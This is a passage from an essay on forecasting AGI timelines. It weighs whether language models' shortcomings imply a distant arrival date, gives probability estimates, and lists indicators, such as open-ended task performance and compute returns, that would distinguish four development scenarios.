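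Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The panel's poor record on benchmarks is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong, because the institute's milestone requires excellent performance in every occupation, including those whose results are hard to measure.

### If language models fall short, is AGI far off?

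In the mixed forecast, someone certain that the present approach will fail would lower the chance of AGI by 2031 from 42.5% to 25%. That is a large reduction, but a 25% chance within five years does not support the common inference from "language models won't be enough" to "advanced AI is decades away".

The inference is weaker over a longer period. For a change as big as the transformer, Lindy's law gives a 53% chance of a successor within ten years. If scaling the successor takes two more years, there is about an even chance of AGI by the end of 2038, even without any contribution from the present approach. If the successor must be as big a change as deep learning, the chance is 38%.

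A critic needs a further premise to reach a distant date. One possibility is that AI needs several new ideas. If it needed two, and each independently had a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, the chance of getting both in time would be about 6%. Another possibility is that the successor to language models will be slow to scale, for example because it needs large amounts of robot data. Both premises are plausible, but neither follows from the weaknesses of language models.

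Several prominent people who doubt that scaling current methods will be enough don't conclude that advanced AI is far off. Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he expected a system that learns as well as a person in about 5 to 20 years. Steven Byrnes expects language models to fall short and thinks their successor could go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two years. If he is right, language models could disappoint for a decade and people would still have little warning before superintelligence arrived.

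The argument that scaling will eventually work doesn't by itself support a date of 2027. The present approach could be sufficient and still take until the 2040s if each further improvement in open-ended work required much more compute and spending stopped growing.

### Signs that would tell the cases apart

The four cases should look different within a few years.

| Sign | Present approach is enough | Successor needs scale | Successor needs little compute | Stall with no successor |
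|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended work that no program can grade | Improves with each generation | Stays poor until laboratories scale up a new method | Stays poor, then improves suddenly | Stays poor |
| Ratio of benchmark task length to real task length | Shrinks | Grows, then shrinks | Grows, then collapses | Grows |
| Gain from each tenfold increase in compute | Stays steady | Falls, then rises | No longer separates the best systems from the rest | Falls |
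| Source of the best new systems | Laboratories with the most compute | The same laboratories, using a different method | Possibly a group with few chips | Existing models, at lower prices |

At the end of 2026 the signs are mixed. The largest laboratories still produce the best models, and overall benchmark progress is fast. The best model in Epoch AI's tests of open-ended work improved between October and November, but Hong found that no model fully met the standard on any task, and the ratio of benchmark performance to performance on real work has been growing.

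*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, says that if AGI was a few years away, there should be major progress on nearly every item in its list of indicators by 2026. Several items have come true, including continued gains in reasoning, longer tasks and rising spending on data centres. Others have come true only partly or not at all. The list included at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably one that let AI learn continuously, but the leading models still don't learn that way. Either AGI needs fewer breakthroughs than the list implies, or it is further away than the recent pace suggests.

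In the post's slow scenario, AI speeds up the work of AI researchers "by only a factor of two". METR's estimate for Anthropic is a similar number, but it represents a much larger effect because it measures the overall rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues explain that making progress 1.7 times as fast takes far more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since research also depends on computing power for experiments. If the overall speedup keeps rising through 2027, that would be strong evidence for the fast scenario. If it stays near a factor of two while AI's research judgement improves little, the case for a missing idea would be stronger.

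A cheap successor would be the hardest to detect early, because it would not show up in data on chips or spending. The best early sign would be a rival method whose advantage grew with each increase in compute, over at least a thousandfold range, even if language models were still better at everything customers pay for.

A single sign should change a forecast only moderately. Suppose steady improvement in open-ended work during 2027 is 80% likely if the present approach is enough and 30% likely if it isn't. Seeing it would raise the estimated chance that the present approach is enough from 50% to 73%, and the chance of AGI by 2031 from 42.5% to 50%. Not seeing it would lower the two chances to 22% and 33%.
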